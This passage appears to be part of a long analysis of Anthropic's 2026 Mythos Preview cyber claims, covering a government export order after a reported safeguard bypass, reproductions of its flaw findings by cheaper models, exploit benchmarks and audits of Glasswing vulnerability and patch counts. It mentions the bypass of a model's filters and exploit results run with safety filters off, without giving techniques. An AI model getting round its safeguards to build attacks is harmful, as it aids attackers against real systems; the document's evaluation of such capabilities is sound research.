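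Anthropic had more evidence by 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, the Amazon findings were not evidence that the bypass gave access to Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. But someone might still have got more from the same bypass, and testers would have had to try it to find out. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

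The expected-loss rule can't settle the dispute without the government's estimate of p. But C was high, since Anthropic's customers, including security teams using the models for defence, lost access to both for more than two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A less disruptive precaution also turned out to be possible. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Whether the order was reasonable therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic really refused to make such a fix on 12 June.

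Anthropic's positions in April and June are compatible. In April it asked others to prepare for abilities they couldn't check, and each could decide how much to do. In June the government imposed the burden by law on a company that wasn't allowed to weigh the evidence. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

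Members of Congress asked for much the same. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four representatives from both parties asked Lutnick what standard of evidence he had used and whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, faced similar questions at a House hearing. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and that no review by other agencies was required. Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre.

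Anthropic has since proposed a way of rating bypasses so that companies and governments can agree in advance when to act. The rating would cover how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. A government could publish the scores while keeping the details secret.

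### Alarms as marketing

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, eight weeks after announcing a model too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* put the expected valuation at close to $1 trillion. A warning that a product is alarmingly powerful also advertises it, and a developer can issue one without showing that the product works.

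That is a good reason to lower p, but not to zero. If the bank in the example halves its estimate to 10%, patching faster still passes the test, and paying the premium fails by a wider margin. Decisions that send money to the claimant deserve the most suspicion. The listing also can't explain AISI's results.

Warnings can also harm the company that issues them. Anthropic had lobbied to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon, and Sacks used that lobbying as an argument against the company. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, advised Anthropic to "shut up about how dangerous its models are" because governments do not like to hear it. If the warnings were only marketing, they were harming the company by June.

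### False alarms and missing proof

Anyone who acts on warnings that they think are 20% likely to be true should expect four in five to be false, even if their estimates are perfect. Each warning may still be worth acting on, but people who have rushed to patch their systems four times for nothing may ignore the fifth. The decision to act should therefore take into account the trust that a false alarm would lose, which further strengthens the case for precautions that take little money or effort.

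It can be hard to tell a false alarm from a successful precaution. If banks patch quickly and no wave of attacks follows, the warning may have been wrong or the patching may have worked. Whoever issues the warning can make this easier by including a claim that others can check whether or not disaster follows. Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws can be checked in this way, since maintainers will eventually confirm or reject them.

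The most serious objection is that precaution can become a reason never to supply proof. The danger justifies secrecy, which prevents checking, and once everyone has acted on the warning, the person who gave it has little reason to produce the evidence. One remedy is to let the precaution lapse after a deadline unless the evidence has been released, at least to independent experts with access to secret material. Anthropic's April promise came with a deadline, but Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and the four representatives had to ask him what would end it.

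## Do cheaper models repeating the Mythos findings refute the claim?

Outsiders could test part of Anthropic's April claim before the company published its report, because Anthropic had explained a handful of patched flaws in detail and anyone could point a public model at the same code. In the weeks after the launch, several researchers did this, and their models found some of the same flaws for a few dollars. By June, flyingpenguin was advising buyers to treat AI flaw-finding as a commodity. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) had already described a smaller, cheaper model as "just as good" if the user gave it more help.

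Defenders of the claim reply that spotting a flaw somebody has already described is much easier than finding it unprompted, and that building a working attack is harder still. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an attack to a lockpick and argues that the models in the best-known repetition described how a lockpick might work but did not make one or try it on a lock.

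Finding and exploiting a flaw takes several steps: choosing where to look, spotting the flaw, ruling out false alarms and building an exploit to prove how serious it is. Each repetition of the findings is evidence only about the steps it repeats.

### Spotting a flaw in code the tester picked out

The best-known repetition comes from Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he extracted the one function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, added a note on where its data comes from, and sent it to eight models in a single request each. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, which can run on one consumer graphics card, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

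On 9 April, Fort added an update after Chase Brower pointed out on X that the smallest model also reported a flaw in the fixed version of the function. Fort ran both versions through the models again. The six models with three results for each version flagged the vulnerable code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the fixed code in 12 of 18. A warning from these models was only one and a half times as likely on the vulnerable code as on the fixed code. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time.

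The models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw, which depends on what happens when very large numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, declared the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledged that the prompts often contained hints and that the scores were an upper bound on how well the models would do searching on their own.

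### Searching a larger body of code

A week later, Fort tried to remove the hand-picking in *System Over Model*. A simple program called nano-analyzer gave models a whole file at a time. One request produced a briefing on the file, another looked for flaws, and several more checked each suspected flaw sceptically. Six models got the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, with nothing to direct them to the right function. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed file in only 1 of 18. A warning was now 13 times as likely on the vulnerable code, even though some of the models were the same as before. This is good evidence for Fort's argument that the surrounding software matters a great deal. However, the count excludes false alarms elsewhere in the file.

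In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the security company Vidoc also told the models which file to examine. It ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding tool. Each model split the file into chunks, and a separate copy of it then examined each chunk. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in three out of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL. Vidoc reported no runs on fixed code.

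In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar went further and searched a whole subsystem, running Fort's program on about 50 files with two small open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B reported a safety check that the code doesn't have. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found the flaw, but the program discarded it after the checking rounds gave conflicting results. When clearbluejar repeated the step that had failed, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 scans of the file, and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14 rounds of checking.

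False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's search produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw clearbluejar was looking for. An extra stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 to 5. The FreeBSD flaw was not among the 30, so clearbluejar fed it to the new stage separately, and it passed all five times. The parts of the system work, but no single run went from 50 files to a short list that included the flaw.

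Finding unknown flaws is stronger evidence than finding known ones again. Fort ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code without telling it where to look. Hundreds of findings passed the program's checks. Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected code confirmed one, and its security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. All of Fort's work that weekend cost under $100.

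Niels Provos added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw to the system in 1998. *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes Provos running a home-built harness on that code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code, and Opus 4.6 then crashed a test machine with it, with some steering from Provos. Provos knew exactly what to look for, so this is weak evidence about unprompted discovery. But after some improvements, the harness found previously unreported flaws in widely used software without such steering. One run, using the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.1, found an 18-year-old flaw. Provos withheld the names of the projects while their maintainers worked on fixes, so readers could not check these findings at the time.

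AISLE has since reported more flaws that outsiders can check. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counted three public CVEs each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same FreeBSD release cycle. AISLE's *Control Is the New Frontier in Security AI* reports that the company found six flaws in curl, a heavily audited file-transfer tool, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none, and that the maintainers fixed all six. These results reflect AISLE's staff and software as well as its models.

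Cisco's June comparison was by far the largest, but it tells outsiders the least. Cisco ran six frontier models, including Mythos Preview, in one harness over 1.8 billion lines of code and reported a false-positive rate under 3%. It called the model "the accelerant" and the harness "the engine". Cybertzar's *Cisco sings Mythos' praises* (2026) noted that Cisco did not disclose how many bugs the models found. flyingpenguin's *Cisco’s Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus* took the post as evidence that the models are interchangeable, but complained that it described no method. Without a score for each model, readers can't tell whether the six did equally well. They also can't compare Cisco's rate with the roughly 30% that Palo Alto Networks saw with Mythos Preview and other models, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

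### An exploit with a person's help

Only the security firm Calif repeated the exploit. FreeBSD published its advisory on the flaw on 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell*, the firm gave Claude the advisory on 29 March and asked for a working attack, which Claude delivered the same day after about four hours of work. Calif did not name the model, but flyingpenguin identifies it as Opus 4.6.

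Calif, unlike Anthropic, published its prompts. Some of the 44 only asked for a better write-up, but others steered the attack. Calif's staff rejected approaches that would not have worked from outside the machine, told Claude to proceed step by step, and directed it to another working exploit as an example for part of the job. Anthropic said nobody took part after the initial request to Mythos Preview. Calif also pointed out that FreeBSD lacked some defences that a modern Linux system has.

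A later post, Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, added that Opus 4.6 had audited FreeBSD in March and returned 39 confirmed findings, three of which became working attacks. Calif again published the prompts so that readers could judge how much its staff had steered the model. This repetition narrows the gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor the most, because it covers both finding new flaws and exploiting them.

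| Test | Models | Code shown and guidance | False alarms | Cost | Step repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, one function | Eight, mostly small or open-weight | The faulty function, with context | Flagged the fixed code in 12 of 18 runs | From $0.11 per million tokens | Spotting the flaw; models discussed an exploit but built none |
| Fort, one file | Six, from 3.6 billion active parameters up to GPT-5.4 | The right file, but not the function | Flagged the fixed code in 1 of 18 runs | Under $100, including the kernel searches | Finding the flaw within a file; no exploit |
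| Fort, FreeBSD kernel | GPT-5.4-nano | About 35,000 files, no guidance | Hundreds of findings, most of them unreviewed | Included above | Searching for new flaws; no exploit |
| Vidoc | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 | The right file; the model chose the chunks | No figures | Under $30 a file | Finding the flaw within a file; no exploit |
| Provos, OpenBSD | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The faulty code, with some steering | No figures | $30 to $150 per investigation | Spotting the flaw and triggering a crash |
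| Clearbluejar | gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B | About 50 files in the right subsystem | 29 of Gemma's 30 findings | About $12 | Searching a subsystem, with repeats; no exploit |
| Calif, March | Claude, reportedly Opus 4.6 | The public advisory | Not applicable | About four hours of model time | Building the exploit, with human prompts |
| Cisco | Six frontier models, including Mythos Preview | 1.8 billion lines | Under 3%, by its own count | Not disclosed | None of the Mythos findings; a search of its own |

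Most of these researchers have something to sell. AISLE and Vidoc sell the kind of system they say matters more than the model, and clearbluejar teaches a course on such workflows. That is a reason to examine their designs closely, but much of the work is easy to check because Fort and clearbluejar published their code, which anyone can rerun for a few dollars.

### Did the models remember the FreeBSD flaw?

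Critics also doubt that Mythos Preview discovered the FreeBSD flaw. According to flyingpenguin, the faulty code came from the University of Michigan, and MIT fixed its own copy in 2007. FreeBSD imported the unfixed version in 2008 and never applied the fix. Ottenheimer argues that the 2007 fix was in the model's training data, so the model may have recalled it instead of working out the flaw.

This weakens the usual argument that a model can't be remembering a zero-day, because someone had already corrected the same mistake in a related program. Ottenheimer can't know what Anthropic trained on, but a model trained on large amounts of public code has probably seen a fix that old. Even so, the model could have seen the fix and still found the FreeBSD flaw by reading the code.

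Even if the model relied on memory, the flaw was real and FreeBSD's users were exposed to it. Noticing that a project has missed someone else's fix is useful, but a finding that relied on memory would be weaker evidence that the model can find flaws unlike any it has seen. The same doubt applies to the cheaper models, which probably learned from much of the same public code. It may even apply to the bug that FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed for Fort, which Fort describes as a missing fix from 2017. The FreeBSD flaw is therefore a poor test of whether any of these models can discover new kinds of flaws.

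Several kinds of evidence would help to separate recall from discovery:

- **Fixed versions of the same code.** A model that merely associates a function with a flaw should also flag the fixed version. Most of the models in Fort's single-function test did so, though careless reading would have the same effect.
- **Disguised code.** Testers could rename everything and rearrange the function while keeping the flaw. A model that relies on recognition should do much worse, and one that follows the logic should do about as well.
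- **The record of the run.** Anthropic's record could show whether Mythos Preview mentioned the MIT fix. Silence would prove little, because a model needn't mention everything that influences it.
- **Flaws reported after training ended.** Ideally, the code should be new as well, so that no older relative of it has a published fix.

Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain, that attackers had already exploited. Each model had eight tries per contract. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, and it took $35 million in simulated funds, $15 million more than the next model. The attacks were reported after every model's training data ended, so recall of them can't explain the result. However, the sample is small, and Anthropic ran the test on its own models.

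The cheaper models have similar evidence in their favour. Fort tested six of them on the 26-year-old FreeBSD memory error, which nobody is known to have reported before. They found it in 17 of 19 runs, but Fort already knew which file to give them.

### Two benchmarks for building exploits

Benchmarks published in May test exploitation, the step that most of the repetitions left out. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for each flaw, so they didn't have to discover anything. Every model used the same harness, with up to 300 turns per attempt, against V8 with its normal defences on. The benchmark counts 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. A program checks each one, so the score doesn't depend on a person's or a model's opinion.

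Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 did once when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. A later leaderboard included runs in which the harness automatically reminded models to keep working. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that on this leaderboard Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 flaws and averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on two and averaged 5.51. According to AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026), a full exploit typically cost about $220 with Mythos Preview, while the cheapest one by GPT-5.5 cost $14.

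*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, a model got an input that triggers it and had two hours to turn that input into an attack. Wang and colleagues first switched off standard defences, then reran the successful cases with the defences on.

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Still working with defences on |
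|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The last three are the models that Vidoc and Provos had used to find flaws. Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in every Vidoc run, but built about a tenth as many exploits as Mythos Preview. Evidently, a model's success at finding flaws doesn't reliably show how well it can exploit them. GPT-5.5 came much closer and beat Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, by 22 exploits to 12, but it got these results with its safety filters off. With the normal filters on, OpenAI's system blocked every attempt, so an ordinary customer could not have used this ability.

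Anthropic was involved in both benchmarks. It ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the results to Lee and Brumley, who verified them but published transcripts only for the public models. *ExploitGym* has two Anthropic researchers among its authors, along with people from OpenAI and Google, but its academic authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials for that benchmark.

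The ExploitGym comparison was not entirely equal. Most models used their own developer's harness, but GLM-5.1 ran in Anthropic's. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. In the runs Anthropic did, Claude alone judged whether an attack had used the intended flaw. In a check of 58 attacks against human judgement, Claude accepted 32, two of them wrongly. At that rate, about ten of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to explain its lead.

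Memory could also have helped on ExploitBench, because the flaws are public and some have published exploits. Lee read Mythos Preview's attempts and found one that followed a plan Lee had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Lee wrote that no public information existed on that technique and that the model had executed it "cleanly and flawlessly".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. It explained that the two had looked equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one partners received in April, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate them.

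Epoch found much less evidence of a jump in discovery. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they published 262% more. But Anthropic had just given its partners free credits, so they may simply have searched harder. On curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

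### Which parts of the claim survive

The repetitions confirm that the flaws are real. Maintainers had already established that by fixing them, but it helps that people without access to Mythos Preview could find the same errors in the old code.

These results weaken the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws. Public models found some of the announced flaws once a person had chosen the file, and found new ones with less guidance. A company without access to Mythos Preview therefore had little reason to wait for it before checking its own code. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), the security executive Phil Venables said that companies that panicked over being left out could have run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and found plenty of flaws to worry about.

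The repetitions don't establish that the cheaper models are as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws, because nobody gave them all the same code and budget and counted what each found. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that a model running on local hardware came close to frontier models in the number of findings, but warned that "finding count parity is not capability parity". Mythos Preview's advantage could be large or small on a search of a million files, where false alarms are a much bigger problem.

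The repetitions barely weaken the claim about building exploits. Calif showed that an earlier model could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with a person's help, so that exploit is weaker evidence of a new ability than it first seemed. But none of the repetitions measured how often a cheaper model could build exploits without help, and Mythos Preview scored well above every model its critics had used on the benchmarks. Even Vidoc Security's *Why Mythos Doesn't Change Much* calls the model "a step change", though it describes the model as part of an existing upward trend.

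### A test that would settle the dispute

A fair test of discovery would use flaws reported after every model's training data ended, preferably in code written since then. Testers would prepare a vulnerable and a fixed version of each target, a subsystem of about 50 files. The models would have no internet access and would not be told which version they had. This design would largely remove the advantage of having seen the flaws in training, and it would count false alarms on fixed code as well as successes.

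The number of flaws matters. Suppose the cheaper model finds 30% of them and Mythos Preview finds 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives about 90 flaws. Because both models would search the same code, somewhat fewer might be enough. At $200 per target, 90 flaws in two versions each would cost $36,000 per model.

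Every model should get the same dollar budget for each target. At the prices Fort listed, GPT-5.4-nano could process about 100 times as much text as Mythos Preview for the same money, which is the trade Fort argues for. The cost should include the time people spend checking the reports, or a model that produces many false alarms would look cheaper than it is. Lee and Brumley object that a spending cap penalises expensive models and mixes ability with pricing, so the testers could repeat the test with an equal number of turns, which would measure ability better.

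The testers would run every model in every harness, for example Anthropic's, AISLE's and a plain public one, to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. If changing the harness alters the scores more than changing the model does, Fort and Cisco are right that the value lies more in the harness than in the model. Cisco may already have part of the answer, since it ran six models in one harness and could publish a score for each.

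The testers would then give each model the same flaws to exploit, with normal defences on and no further human prompts, and publish the full record of each run. They should state in advance how large a gap would count as a real advantage. Anthropic would have to provide access to the April version of Mythos Preview, but someone else should choose the code and run the trials.

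## What Anthropic's promised report delivered and what its counts show

While outsiders were testing other models on the patched flaws, Anthropic published its own figures. Since promising on 7 April to report within 90 days, it has issued an update, a public ledger, a survey of partners and several revisions of its totals, but it has not called any of them the 90-day report.

### From April to November

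On 22 May, halfway to the deadline, Anthropic published an "initial update" on Project Glasswing. The company described a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, cited outside testers and launched the dashboard and ledger that track its findings. It gave mostly totals and a few examples, and promised "much more detail about what we've learned" once users had widely installed the patches.

In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced a larger programme, with members in the US and abroad, and plans to expand it again. Meanwhile the ledger did not change. On 9 June Garrity noted that ten findings had passed the 90-day disclosure window without Anthropic disclosing them, and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw from the April launch, which Anthropic has since added. Three weeks after the July deadline, Garrity (2026) reported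 in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 findings were overdue. Anthropic dates its later updates to 26 August, 2 October and 2 November.

On 6 October Anthropic published its largest vulnerability count so far. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000, about a quarter, were rated critical or high. The partner figure came from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, adds that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed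 how many flaws they had patched.

Neither article explains what a partner had to do to call a flaw verified, and much of the code is private, so outsiders can't check the 129,000. The estimate of five times as many is even weaker because it seems to depend on the other partners having found flaws at a similar rate, but partners with impressive results had more reason to share them.

Two days later Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers opt in. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company describing the output as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Anthropic no longer had enough people to check what its models found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the company had more than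 29,000 candidate flaws by then and had manually reviewed only about 6,000.

### Whether the May update was the report

By November Anthropic had added a notice about its October access programme to the page with its April promise, but nothing on that page is labelled a 90-day report. Garrity, who has followed the project since April, mentions no such report in his posts from late July, September and November. Anthropic could have published one somewhere less visible, but then Garrity, the person most likely to notice it, would have missed it.

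The May update could count as an early delivery. Anthropic published it within 90 days to discuss "what we've learned", and it gave the number of serious flaws fixed and described new tools for defenders. Anthropic had not promised any particular amount of evidence in April, so it is hard to argue that the update broke the promise. But Anthropic called the update "initial" and said much more detail would follow, which told readers to expect another report. By 6 July it had neither published that detail on its ledger nor, as far as these pages show, said that it owed nothing more.

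Anthropic had also planned to develop practical recommendations with security organisations on topics such as disclosure and patching. The May update gave a short list of advice, including faster patching and multi-factor login, and Anthropic described this advice as "not new".

In May Anthropic also promised a full technical analysis "in the coming weeks" of the wolfSSL flaw that would let an attacker forge website certificates. The ledger now has a card that explains the flaw in full, with a reveal date of 2 June, and this may be the promised analysis. Outsiders probably could not read the card on that date, because Garrity (2026) saw nothing new on the ledger until the update in late August. In September, Garrity warned in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger's reveal dates did not match when findings became visible. It is unclear whether Anthropic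 also published a separate analysis of the exploit.

### How 23,019 candidates became "nearly 3,900"

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model has produced and nobody has yet checked. In May Anthropic reported 23,019 candidates in open-source code. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, and people had reviewed 1,752 of those. Six outside security firms did most of the reviews, and Anthropic did a few.

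The reviewers judged 1,587 of the 1,752 to be real, a true positive rate of 90.6%. They agreed that 1,094, or 62.4%, were high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had claimed. Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

Anthropic said it was on track to have found "nearly 3,900" serious flaws even if the model found nothing more. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of them. The other 2,779 or so are a forecast of how many of the 4,450 unreviewed findings would be confirmed.

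The forecast assumes that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. If reviewers had drawn their 1,752 findings at random, the sampling error would be small. The 95% confidence interval for the share that held up would be about 60% to 65%, or roughly 3,700 to 4,000 flaws in total. But Anthropic did not describe the choice as random. Reviewers may have started with the clearest reports or the best-known projects, in which case the rest could hold up much less often. If the unreviewed findings held up only half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

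Anthropic also had to assume that the findings were distinct flaws, but by November it had found many duplicates among those it had reported. On the other hand, the forecast leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, and reviewers would probably have raised a few of those to high.

The April announcement of "thousands" of serious flaws therefore had good support by May, though outside reviewers had confirmed only about one thousand in open-source code. As of the November dashboard, outside firms had rated at least 1,411 ledger findings high or critical, but these came from several Claude models.

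### Two ways to divide 75 fixes

By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Those 75 were 0.3% of the 23,019 candidates.

The 14% covers only flaws that maintainers had been told about, and most maintainers had been working on their reports for only a few weeks, well inside the 90-day window. The 0.3% is a share of all candidates, and maintainers could not fix almost all of them because they had never seen them. It also counts only fixes to serious flaws, while the candidates include every severity. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by then and maintainers had fixed 97, which is 6% of the reports and 0.4% of the candidates.

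In June, Schneier on Security called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and suspected "something fishy about the data". The short time and the shortage of reviewers explain most of the low patch count. Anthropic had sent maintainers only 7% of its candidates, and several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also thought its count missed some fixes, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic has to scan the code to find the fix.

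Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but did not explain how it calculated this. If the average covers only the 75 fixed flaws, it leaves out the 455 that maintainers had not yet fixed, and the true average must be longer.

Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch. Anthropic says they were faster because they did not have to go through volunteer maintainers and coordinated disclosure. This weaker model led to far more fixes than Mythos Preview did in open-source code, so the number of fixes reflects who does the repairs more than which model found the flaws.

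### The November dashboard

The totals on Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November are larger at every stage.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 (all severities) |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| of which without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
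| Patched, as a share of reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled while the number of reports tripled. This doesn't prove that maintainers became faster, because older reports had had more time to be patched, but patching does not appear to have collapsed.

The bigger change is in the number of findings waiting for review. In the weeks after Anthropic announced OSS Scanner, the number of candidates rose by almost 9,000, while the number reviewed rose by only a few hundred. Garrity estimated in June that, at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get its 23,019 May candidates to maintainers. That pace included 1,129 reports that had skipped outside review. At the pace of only the 467 that had gone through it, the same list would take about eight years. Anthropic would never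 report every candidate, but 31,590 were still unreviewed by November.

Many reviewed findings are also waiting to be reported. The firms had judged 6,009 valid, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the other 4,147 are repeats or already known, and Anthropic says on its dashboard that limited capacity has delayed reporting many others.

Most of the reports that maintainers received had no outside check. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 (63%) directly, often at the maintainers' request. The 94.2% figure doesn't apply to these reports, and the dashboard includes a warning that they may contain false positives.

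### Why VulnCheck counts 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes and called the result a "staggering failure". It counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard covers every reported flaw that has since been patched. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202. He took it as a sign that nobody had properly reviewed the ledger, and neither he nor Anthropic has explained the difference.

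The ledger most likely marks a finding as fixed only when Anthropic reveals it, which can be 45 days or more after the patch. VulnCheck's breakdown fits this explanation well. It lists 4,866 entries that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083, four short of the dashboard's total of 5,087 reported findings. If this explanation is right, the 412 missing fixes are among the 4,866.

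Using the dashboard's total would also change the trend. VulnCheck wrote that maintainers had fixed just 15 more flaws since September, but the dashboard's total rose by 208. The 15 probably reflects how slowly Anthropic discloses fixed flaws. That slowness is itself a fair complaint, because outsiders can look up the 217 on the ledger but have to take Anthropic's word for most of the other 412.

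VulnCheck also described all 7,349 ledger entries as "made public", though most of them are still sealed.

VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and on which ones attackers use, and Garrity's September post ends by inviting readers to a demonstration. The company gains if customers conclude that most new flaws don't matter and that they need help picking out the rest. But Garrity keeps his list of CVEs credited to Anthropic in a public repository, so readers can check it. By November it had 442 entries, compared with 230 CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard. He searches more widely, including through changes to the Linux kernel, while Anthropic counts only findings on its ledger.

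### What "valid" includes

On Anthropic's dashboard, a valid finding is one that an outside firm has confirmed as a real bug. Valid findings can include bugs that someone else had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic warns that the firms can make mistakes and treats the number of patches as a more reliable guide to impact, though a slow one.

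A duplicate is still a real bug, so it doesn't lower the true positive rate. This answers one of VulnCheck's objections, that it was odd for the rate to rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawn findings grew in number. Because duplicates count as true positives, a high rate doesn't show that the findings were new or that anyone needed them.

VulnCheck seems to have misread the duplicates as well. They rose from 2 in September to about 1,670, which Garrity blamed on delays, arguing that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate on the ledger as a repeat of one of its own findings. Flaws that others already knew about belong among the withdrawn entries, which rose from 245 to 419 for various reasons. Delays may explain some of the withdrawals but can't explain the duplicates.

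The duplicates show that the earlier totals were too high. According to Poireault, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers by the time OSS Scanner launched. The November dashboard lists 3,225 because Anthropic stopped counting repeats and some withdrawn findings. In effect, more than a third of the reports in its October figure were repeats or withdrawn findings, and maintainers had presumably spent time on some of them.

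### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Claude, the outside firms and the maintainers rate severity separately, and the ratings tend to fall in that order.

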